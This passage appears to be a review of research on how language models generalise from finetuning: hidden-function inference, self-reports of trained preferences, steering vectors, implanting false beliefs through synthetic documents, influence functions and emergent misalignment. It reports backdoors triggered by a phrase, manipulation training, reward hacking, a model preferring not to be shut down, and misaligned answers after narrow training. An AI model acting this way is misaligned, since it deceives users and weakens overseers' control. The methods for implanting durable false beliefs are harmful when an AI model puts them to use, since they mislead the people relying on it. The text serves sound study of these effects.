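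Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because even a well-known fact may be hard for a model to use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model infer something new, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. How easily a linear probe could read the facts before finetuning was a better predictor than recall of whether they would support new inferences. The study tested statistical inferences rather than two-hop questions, but it supports the other experiments' conclusion that recall is a poor test of whether a model can use a fact. Researchers could test the familiarity explanation directly by inventing new bridges and varying how many other facts and combinations the model learns about each one.

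## Inferring implications and patterns that no text states

In the two-hop experiments, the training data stated both facts and the model only had to combine them. In other experiments, the model had to infer a fact from a pattern across many training examples, none of which stated it. Researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because induction means drawing a general conclusion from particular cases.

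### Hidden functions, cities and coins

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on short Python programs. Each program called a function with a random six-letter name and printed its output for one whole number. For example, one function divided by 3 and rounded down, so it returned 6 for an input of 19. The training data didn't include a definition of any of the 19 functions.

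When asked for a definition, the model could write correct code for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but it struggled with some that combined multiplication and addition. It could also work out the input from the output, although it was trained only to predict outputs from inputs. The reversal curse probably doesn't apply here because inverting x + 14 is a general skill from pretraining, whereas nothing in pretraining links an invented person to an invented film.

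A model might answer "x + 14" to any such question, so the researchers also measured how often it gave that definition for the other functions' names. A model that picked among the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. The finetuned model did much better than this baseline on definitions, but when applying one function to the output of another, it did only 6% better than the baseline for that task.

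Four more tasks hid different kinds of information:

| Task | What each training example contained | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from "City 50337" to a known city at least 2,000 km away | Named the hidden city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named, biased coin | Its probabilities distinguished a 70% bias from an 80% bias in 22 of 24 finetuned models |
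| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd | Gave the correct values a probability of 80% on average |
| Mixture | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Picked out the two functions more often than the baseline, but still did poorly |

A model could not infer these answers from any single example. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to distinguish the two coins with 90% confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks.

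GPT-3.5 did worse with the examples in its prompt than after finetuning, the opposite of what happened with reversed facts. The comparison favoured finetuning, which used up to 32,000 relevant examples against 200 in the prompt, and the model wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning. But the result suggests that the finetuned model had probably learned the hidden value during training, rather than recalling its training examples and working out the pattern when it answered.

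### Describing a learned preference

The hidden pattern can also be in the model's own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they then asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" and got the answer "Risk-seeking". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such self-descriptions unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report on themselves.

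There are few possible answers to a question about risk, so a model could get it right by favouring words to do with risk. Plunkett and colleagues used a harder test, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes their finding as the most carefully controlled positive result in this area. They invented a set of people and gave each one a random weight, from −100 to 100, for each of five attributes of a product. They finetuned two models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, then asked the models how heavily each attribute had counted. The models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Because the original weights were random, the models couldn't have got this result from common sense.

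Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked how this ability develops in Qwen3-32B, an open model. After 1,000 updates, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 updates, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well but not to report accurately.

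Between these two points in training, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports also became much more accurate. This fits the layer-order account of two-hop questions, since a model can report a preference only if the information about it is available before the layers that produce the report.

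Atkinson and colleagues also measured to what extent choosing and reporting depended on the same parts of the finetuned weights. The similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. The two groups' scores overlapped, so some accurate reports may not come from whatever causes the choices.

These results don't mean that models generally know how they behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the models themselves. Any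 self-knowledge a model gains from finetuning on a consistent habit may therefore be limited to that habit.

### How a constant push can look like an inference

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what finetuning changed in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They finetuned it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common method that leaves the model's matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much smaller trained matrices.

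They recorded the vector that an adapter in a single layer added to the activations at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line, though their size and sign could vary, even though the adapter could have added a quite different vector at each token.

The researchers then left out the adapter and trained one steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. On the risk, function and location tasks, the steering vector produced the unstated answers at least as well as the adapters did. It did better partly because adapters in every layer almost completely failed to generalise on functions and locations, perhaps because they overfitted, though adapters in one well-chosen layer did generalise.

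A small example shows how adding one vector could teach a model to describe itself. Suppose a pretrained model has a direction for risk that affects both what it chooses and which words it uses. Each unit of push along this direction raises the score of a risky option by 1 relative to a safe one, and the score of "bold" by 0.8 relative to "cautious". Training on choices finds a push of 3 units:

| | Before | After |
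|---|---|---|
| Risky option's score minus safe option's | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of the risky option | 27% | 88% |
| Score of "bold" minus "cautious" | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "bold" | 18% | 71% |

Pretraining had already linked the direction to both the model's choices and its self-descriptions, so training on the choices also changed the self-descriptions, even though the training data contained none. The model did not infer that it was bold from its choices.

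A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' forum post had already suggested a similar explanation for functions. In this explanation, GPT-3.5 could calculate x − 176, invert it and write it in code before finetuning, and only had to learn that a particular name should activate this concept.

The trained direction is sometimes readable. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to a direction from a model trained to be safe, the top words included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". The direction for Tokyo produced nothing recognisable. For functions, the vectors from five training runs were fairly dissimilar to one another, and even less similar to the difference between the model's activations for the real function and for its codename. Different vectors can therefore have much the same effect, so training doesn't have to find one particular "divide by four" direction.

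### The replication on self-description

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to two more of Betley and colleagues' tasks. In one, a model learned to write insecure code. In the other, it learned to manipulate a person into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself. The table shows the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly:

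| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest possible adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither worked well on the other task. So if finetuning made these models more self-aware, it did so separately for each behaviour.

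The scores support the steering-vector account, but "self-awareness" may overstate what they measure. Some questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, asked for a single word, so a vector that only made the word "risk" more likely would also produce the expected answer. Asking the same model about other people's attitude to risk would help rule this out.

### Cases that don't fit so easily

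For functions and locations, the push wasn't constant, because Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. They had chosen when it should apply, which an ordinary finetuned model has to learn. One vector could also make a model generally risk-seeking, but it couldn't hold the separate preferences of the 100 characters that Atkinson and colleagues used. The model would need something like a different vector for each name.

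Wang and colleagues found that a single vector, always added at the last token, could almost perfectly produce even a backdoor, where the model has to take risks when a trigger phrase is present and avoid them otherwise. The vector probably changes the last token's attention query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the trigger isn't in the prompt, the query has nothing to match. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working.

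Unlike Betley and colleagues' models, however, the model couldn't report that it had a backdoor. The adapters failed too, so the result doesn't show whether a vector could be enough for this. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* suggests that Betley and colleagues' success may have been chance or that Gemma 3 may be too small.

The parity task raises a different problem because the model has to find values that fit many overlapping sums at once. If three hidden values have an odd sum, for example, either all three are 1 or only one is. Adding a vector at each variable's name could store the solution, but that doesn't explain how gradient descent found it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this task, the coin task or the unnamed mixture of functions.

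There is also evidence against a single risk direction like the one in the small example. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models that had no special training on risk. Vectors based on descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but never clearly changed how much risk they took in games. Vectors based on the models' own choices changed their behaviour in all 16 comparisons, but had little effect on their questionnaire answers. The two kinds of vector were almost at right angles to each other.

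Wang and colleagues' trained vector might combine a direction that affects behaviour with one that affects self-description. When Kocielnik and colleagues added one of each together, behaviour and self-description moved the same way in 91% of cases. But it isn't obvious why training on choices alone would produce the part that affects self-description. The variety of the training examples may matter. Kocielnik and colleagues' behaviour vectors each came from a single game and kept only 7% of their effect on another, while Betley's risk task used many kinds of scenario. Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest that finetuning may strengthen an initially weak link, but this can't be the whole explanation, since a trained vector works without changing the model's weights.

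### True and false implications

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, propose another explanation, based on the bias of gradient descent. They finetuned five models on invented people in five cities, with one language for each city. The training data gave everyone's city but only 20% of people's languages, and the models had to predict the rest. In other versions, they paired cities with the wrong languages, or paired unrelated things, such as sports and kinds of music.

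The table shows the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. A model that ranked the five languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.28 |
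| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

All five models learned the link between sport and music to some extent, though none learned it as well as the real link between cities and languages. The link had no exceptions in the training data, so it was a reasonable guess from those data alone, and it is false only because a person's sport doesn't determine their taste in music. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call predictions based on it hallucinations.

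Their explanation uses the nuclear norm, the measure of size that also helped to explain Ma and colleagues' repair of the reversal curse. Suppose four people live in France, and the training data state only Anna's language. We can simplify the model's weights to a table in which training fixes every entry except x:

| Person | Weight for "France" | Weight for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
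| Raul | 1 | x |
| Mina | 1 | x |
| Tom | 1 | x |

Any value of x fits the training data, so the bias of gradient descent determines it:

| x | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 6.00 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.83 |

A learner that minimises the sum of squares leaves x at 0, so it makes no prediction about Raul's language. One that minimises the nuclear norm sets x to about 0.58, so it predicts that Raul speaks French. These numbers don't depend on what the words mean. If the second column were "codes in Java", and Anna were a Java programmer, the nuclear norm learner would predict just as strongly that Raul codes in Java.

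Whether training a transformer favours a small nuclear norm or a small sum of squares depends on how its weights are arranged. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer model with fixed attention, separately training attention's value matrix and the output matrix that follows it leads towards a product with a small nuclear norm. For any given product, the smallest possible sum of squares for the two matrices is twice the product's nuclear norm. Training a single merged matrix leads towards a small sum of squares for that matrix instead.

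The two versions can express the same functions. In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairings, both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices could predict the missing facts. Huang and colleagues prove that the right answer's lead over the others is at least the square root of the ratio of people with both facts to people with only one, capped at 1. With one person with both facts for every three with only one, this bound is 0.58, as in the table. A few complete examples are therefore enough to produce an implication, whether correct or false.

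The proof is for a very simple model that starts without any knowledge. In the experiments, the five large models behaved as the theory predicts, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the nuclear norm was the cause. The theory also doesn't explain why real pairings did better than unrelated ones, a difference the researchers attribute to pretraining.

### Where the two accounts differ

In both accounts, finetuning finds a simple change that affects more than the training examples. This change can be a push along one line or a table whose rows repeat one pattern. Neither account involves the model checking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

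The two accounts differ over where the link comes from. In the steering-vector account, pretraining has already connected Paris with French, or a function with its code, and finetuning only has to activate the right concept. In the nuclear-norm account, the finetuning data create the link, so some people must appear with both facts, but the link need not be real. This account could explain why a model pairs a sport with a kind of music, but it can't easily explain how GPT-3.5 defined a function, because no finetuning example paired any function with its definition.

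Feng and colleagues' experiments favour the first account for real links. OLMo connected a new resident of Tokyo with Japanese even though no finetuning examples paired cities with languages. Huang and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee without such examples.

To separate the accounts more directly, researchers could finetune a pretrained model on both real and invented pairings, changing only the value and output matrices. They would train the two matrices separately in one run and merge them before training in the other. If the nuclear norm is responsible, the invented pairings should generalise only in the first run. If finetuning mostly activates existing concepts, the real pairings should generalise in both. Both results could well occur, since the two mechanisms are compatible.

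### Does it count as reasoning?

Evans counts these cases as out-of-context reasoning because the model learns a way to compress its training data. The commenter who proposed the explanation for functions doubted that "reasoning" was the right word, because by that standard a model might be reasoning every time it produces a token.

If a model reasoned from a hypothesis about a function, the definition it gives should match its calculations. Treutlein checked this after a reader asked. Across models and functions, accuracy on inputs outside the training range correlated only weakly with accuracy on definitions (about 0.16). One model calculated 1.75x correctly for 82% of such inputs, but the definitions it gave included 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x. Its outputs matched the true function much better than its own definitions.

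Training in these experiments can fairly be called "inference", since it combines evidence from hundreds of coin flips or distances into one conclusion. It is harder to justify the word "reasoning" for what the model does when it answers. If the steering-vector account is right, the model uses a concept that training has already selected, though it may still have to reason from there, for example to get from a hidden city to its food. "Reasoning" fits even less well under the nuclear-norm account, because the same arithmetic that correctly predicts Raul's language would also predict, without justification, that he programs in Java.

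## What a model comes to believe from documents

In most of these experiments, a model learned from short statements or repeated examples. Ordinary text is often less direct. A cake recipe that calls for an oven at 350 °F (about 175 °C) presupposes that this is the right temperature without arguing for it. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers imitate this by choosing a claim, generating thousands of varied documents that presuppose it, and finetuning a model on them. They then test whether the model uses the claim in situations that none of the documents mention.

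Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450 °F. For each claim:

1. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type, and then wrote and revised the documents.
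3. They finetuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The web pages make the model less likely to bring up the documents' subject where it isn't relevant. A model trained only on documents about a certain drug, for example, may mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. For the same reason, every synthetic document began with a fixed tag that the model didn't have to predict. The model could then link the subject to the tag instead of mentioning it in unrelated answers.

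In this research, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the finetuned model used a claim when a question didn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They compared it with a model that had the claim in its prompt, and with one in which they had edited specific weights that link a subject to a fact. The finetuned and prompted models used most claims consistently, but the edited model did poorly.

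The prompted and finetuned models behaved differently when the researchers challenged them. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the finetuned one usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

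Slocum and colleagues gave a finetuned Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to think and told it to look for contradictions, but the extra reasoning made little difference. In one answer, the model noted that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe.

How well a claim took depended largely on how plausible it was:

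| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Yes |
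| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The success in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the original model already found many of those events plausible. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

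The last column comes from the second of two tests with linear probes. In the first test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements. It classified most implanted claims as true and the correct facts they replaced as false. But claims given in a prompt also passed this test, even though the prompted model abandoned them when challenged, so passing it is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

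For the stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. They then trained probes to separate the false claims from everything true, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't trained on. Including implanted true claims meant that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic text. A probe that detects false claims may still not be detecting disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and one probe relied partly on features for how normal a statement seemed.

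*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that finetuning models on a single false fact in this way also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones. The method also needs a separate training run for each set of false facts. To avoid separate runs, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag in the prompt. This model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. When they put a new fact in the tag and asked simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. However, the model abandoned the fact more easily under pressure than one finetuned on a single fact.

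Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers. When the tag contained a falsehood, the original model's activations produced many of these words, but the trained model's activations produced no more of them than for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the falsehoods, although the lens can detect only concepts that a single word can express.

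### From answers to decisions

Direct questions can greatly overstate how much a false fact affects a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matched copies on the true versions. In direct tests, the models trained on the false statements preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time.

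The models then played a guessing game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule selected the card that best fitted the answers. It selected the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for their matched copies.

The rule partly explains this small effect, because it corrects single errors and selects the false capital over the true one only if several answers favour it. But the gap appeared before the rule was applied. On questions that distinguished between the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements.

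Slocum and colleagues found that models used implanted claims much more widely in practical tasks. The documents in their experiments were far more varied. They also found obvious falsehoods hard to implant, and a false capital of France is that kind of claim.

Correcting a model's answers doesn't always correct its decisions either. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu retrained the misled models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of comparisons. Their accuracy in the game was then 10.8%, slightly below chance, while models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same retraining. This result is from three runs of one model. In another experiment, the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and the models kept most of their accuracy.

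A model trained on a false story can also repeat only part of it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the figure 183.

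The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led the models to repeat the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but described legal charges never led the models to repeat the arrest claim. A test that searched only for the wrong number would have missed much of the false story.

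### Sources and disclaimers

Slocum and colleagues varied their documents to find out what made a model believe a claim. The most important factors were that the documents agreed with one another and clearly supported the claim. Models began to believe most claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety among the documents had little effect on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones, much as varied biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions about people. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

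A model could learn during training that some sources are more useful than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a model of 2.8 billion weights. They gave historical figures made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained the model on definitions of these names together with questions and answers that used them. Each definition included one of two random strings of letters. Definitions with the first string fitted the answers, while those with the second string didn't. For example, if a definition with the first string identified xyz as Cleopatra, xyz was a queen in the answers too.

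In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on new definitions, with no answers to show which were right. The model later relied more on the new definitions that had the first string. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so this difference must have come from the first stage.

The effect was small, and the researchers don't have a full explanation for it. The first stage may change how updates interact. They found that the gradient from a definition with the reliable string pointed more in the same direction as the gradients from questions about it, even for definitions the model hadn't trained on yet. An update on such a definition would also improve the answers. But when the researchers asked directly who a made-up name referred to, definitions with a completely new string worked better than those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit neatly with the other results.

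These findings may be compatible with Slocum and colleagues' result. Krasheninnikov's strings predicted whether a definition would help with other training examples, whereas nothing in the finetuning documents rewarded attention to who was making a claim. Any preference for credible sources that Llama may have learned in pretraining had little effect in this test.

A model can still believe false claims from documents that carry an explicit warning. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed exactly which parts were false. Both versions reduced belief in the obvious falsehoods but had almost no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were reliable, the model easily recognised that they were false.

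This may happen because the training loss rewards the model for predicting the whole document, including the text after the disclaimer, which still assumes that cakes bake at 450 °F. Learning this claim helps the model predict that text, with or without a warning at the top. The model could instead learn to use the claim only after a disclaimer, but nothing in the training data penalises it for using the claim elsewhere.

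One kind of warning did work, an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with this instruction. When they removed it for testing, the model no longer gave answers based on the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

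A disclaimer differs from a negated sentence, such as "cakes do not bake at 450 °F". Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test of negation by replacing their random strings with "is" and "is not". The model relied more on the "is" statements when asked who a made-up name referred to. But it did not rely on them more when asked about the person's life, such as which country they lived in. The model had apparently learned some of the difference between a statement and its denial, but didn't apply it consistently.

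### Statements that compete with examples

Documents can also describe how a model should behave, while other training data show it behaving differently. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) finetuned Llama-2 7B on conversations in which an assistant always refused to give medical advice. They added statements that the assistant should give advice about particular body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations.

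The statements raised the log-odds of giving advice, rather than refusing, by 0.58. That would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.8%, although the paper gives the equivalent as 3%. The effect was consistent but far too small to change what the model usually did.

A second task tested whether larger models relied more on statements. In the example profiles, 80% of teachers from European countries were men, but a statement said that nearly all teachers in one country absent from the profiles, such as Italy, were women. The statement raised the log-odds of a teacher from that country being a woman by 0.31 in a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion weights and by 0.52 in one with 175 billion. If the examples alone would have given a 20% chance of a woman, these shifts would raise it to about 25% and 30%.

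A model might do this just by linking the words "Italy" and "female". So Meinke and Evans tested the models on capital cities instead of countries, and in another version replaced "female" with words such as "women". The effects became smaller but mostly remained, so matching words can't fully explain them.

Statements can have a much larger effect when there are many more of them and they don't compete with examples. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what their training text said about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action:

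| Training text | Scenarios covered by synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, but there were about 2,800 for each covered scenario, so the first column comes close to testing the models on their training material. The second column is better evidence of generalisation. There, documents about good behaviour still had a large effect, but those about bad behaviour had none.

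All the models then went through the same finetuning for helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the harm from those documents didn't last. The questions were multiple choice, and a model that picks the right description might still act differently when carrying out a task.

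Other experiments also suggest that descriptions can change behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on text that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat on its training tasks but did not demonstrate it. Depending on the documents, this increased or decreased cheating. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment finetuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. Descriptions may therefore have the most effect when the examples can be interpreted in more than one way, whereas in Meinke and Evans's experiments the descriptions conflicted with the examples.

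### Tracing an answer to its documents

Tice and colleagues measured the effect of documents directly, by training models with and without them. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip, so nobody can repeat this for every document in a training set. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They approximate how an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

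influence of z on f = −∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

Here w is the trained weights, z is the document, and f is whatever we want to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. Reading from right to left, the formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z, w) is the gradient of the loss on the document. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller in directions where the other training data hold the weights firmly in place.
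- ∇f(w) converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer.

The one-weight model from the beginning shows how this works. It multiplies its input by w, and training on two examples gave w = 3.2. The total loss is (2w − 6)² + (w − 4)², whose second derivative is 8 + 2 = 10, so H is 10. For an input of 5, the output is 5w = 16, so ∇f is 5.

| Training example | Gradient at w = 3.2 | Influence on w | Influence on the output |
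|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2, output 6 | 1.6 | −0.16 | −0.8 |
| Input 1, output 4 | −1.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

If the second example counted 1% more, the formula predicts the output would rise by 0.008, which is almost exactly right. For an extra copy of the example, it predicts a rise of 0.8, but retraining gives 0.67. The formula is accurate for small changes and less accurate for larger ones.

H is far too large to calculate for a language model. In one with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaced H with an approximation called EK-FAC. This was about as accurate as an older method and much faster, which allowed the researchers to study models with up to 52 billion weights.

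### What influential documents have in common

In one example, an AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most increased the likelihood of this reply. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

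The passages that most influenced the reply of the model with 52 billion weights shared few words with it but had a similar theme. In the most influential one, a spaceship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another describes a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues report that larger models generally showed more abstract patterns of influence, and that the most abstract influences were concentrated in the middle layers. Influence was also spread across many passages, which suggests that models don't usually answer by copying a few memorised texts.

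When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases in a training passage, its influence on the model's output fell almost to zero, even in large models. This is independent evidence for the reversal curse, because it comes from pretrained models rather than from models finetuned on invented facts.

A document can also be useful because it demonstrates a method. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models learn to reason from such documents. A page that works out the slope of one line could help a model find the slope of another, even though the page doesn't contain the answer. If so, the same pages should influence a model's answers to many slope questions, whereas its answer to a question about a single fact should depend mainly on texts about that fact.

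Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training text, so their rankings probably miss some of the most influential passages. To save time, they sometimes preselected passages that shared distinctive words with the question, which could exclude passages related only in meaning. They calculated influence only through the MLP weights, although attention also affects how a model recalls facts. A finetuned assistant wrote the reply about being shut down, but they calculated influence for pretrained models, so the rankings can't show how much finetuning contributed.

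A more basic problem is that influence functions in neural networks often predict poorly what would happen if someone retrained the model with an extra document. Researchers now interpret them as estimating a smaller adjustment that stays close to the trained weights. Grosse and colleagues found that their method estimates this adjustment well, but did not test how closely the adjustment matches real training. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a network, such as the modular addition network's switch from memorising to calculating. An influence score may therefore identify text that supports an ability the model already has, but not the text that first led the model to develop it.

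## How narrow training changes broad behaviour

Finetuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on subjects that the finetuning data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It also advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines (Astral Codex Ten, *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

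Most of the model's answers were still normal. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical insecure code, but with requests that said it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and its apparent purpose seems to matter too.

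Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, so the examples don't have to be malicious. But Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in which the effect largely failed to appear across models with published weights.

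### Bird names and sports teams

Narrow training can also cause broad changes other than misalignment. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use 19th-century bird names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model's output then included the claim that a woman's proper place was in the home.

Most people who wrote "Brown Titlark" lived in the 19th century, and their texts also contain the social views of the time. Pretraining would have taught the model these associations, so finetuning on such names may have strengthened a general representation of the period.

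If such associations spread reliably, a model that supports sports teams from the American South might also become more conservative. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name southern teams as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry then asked both copies nine political questions, which they answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

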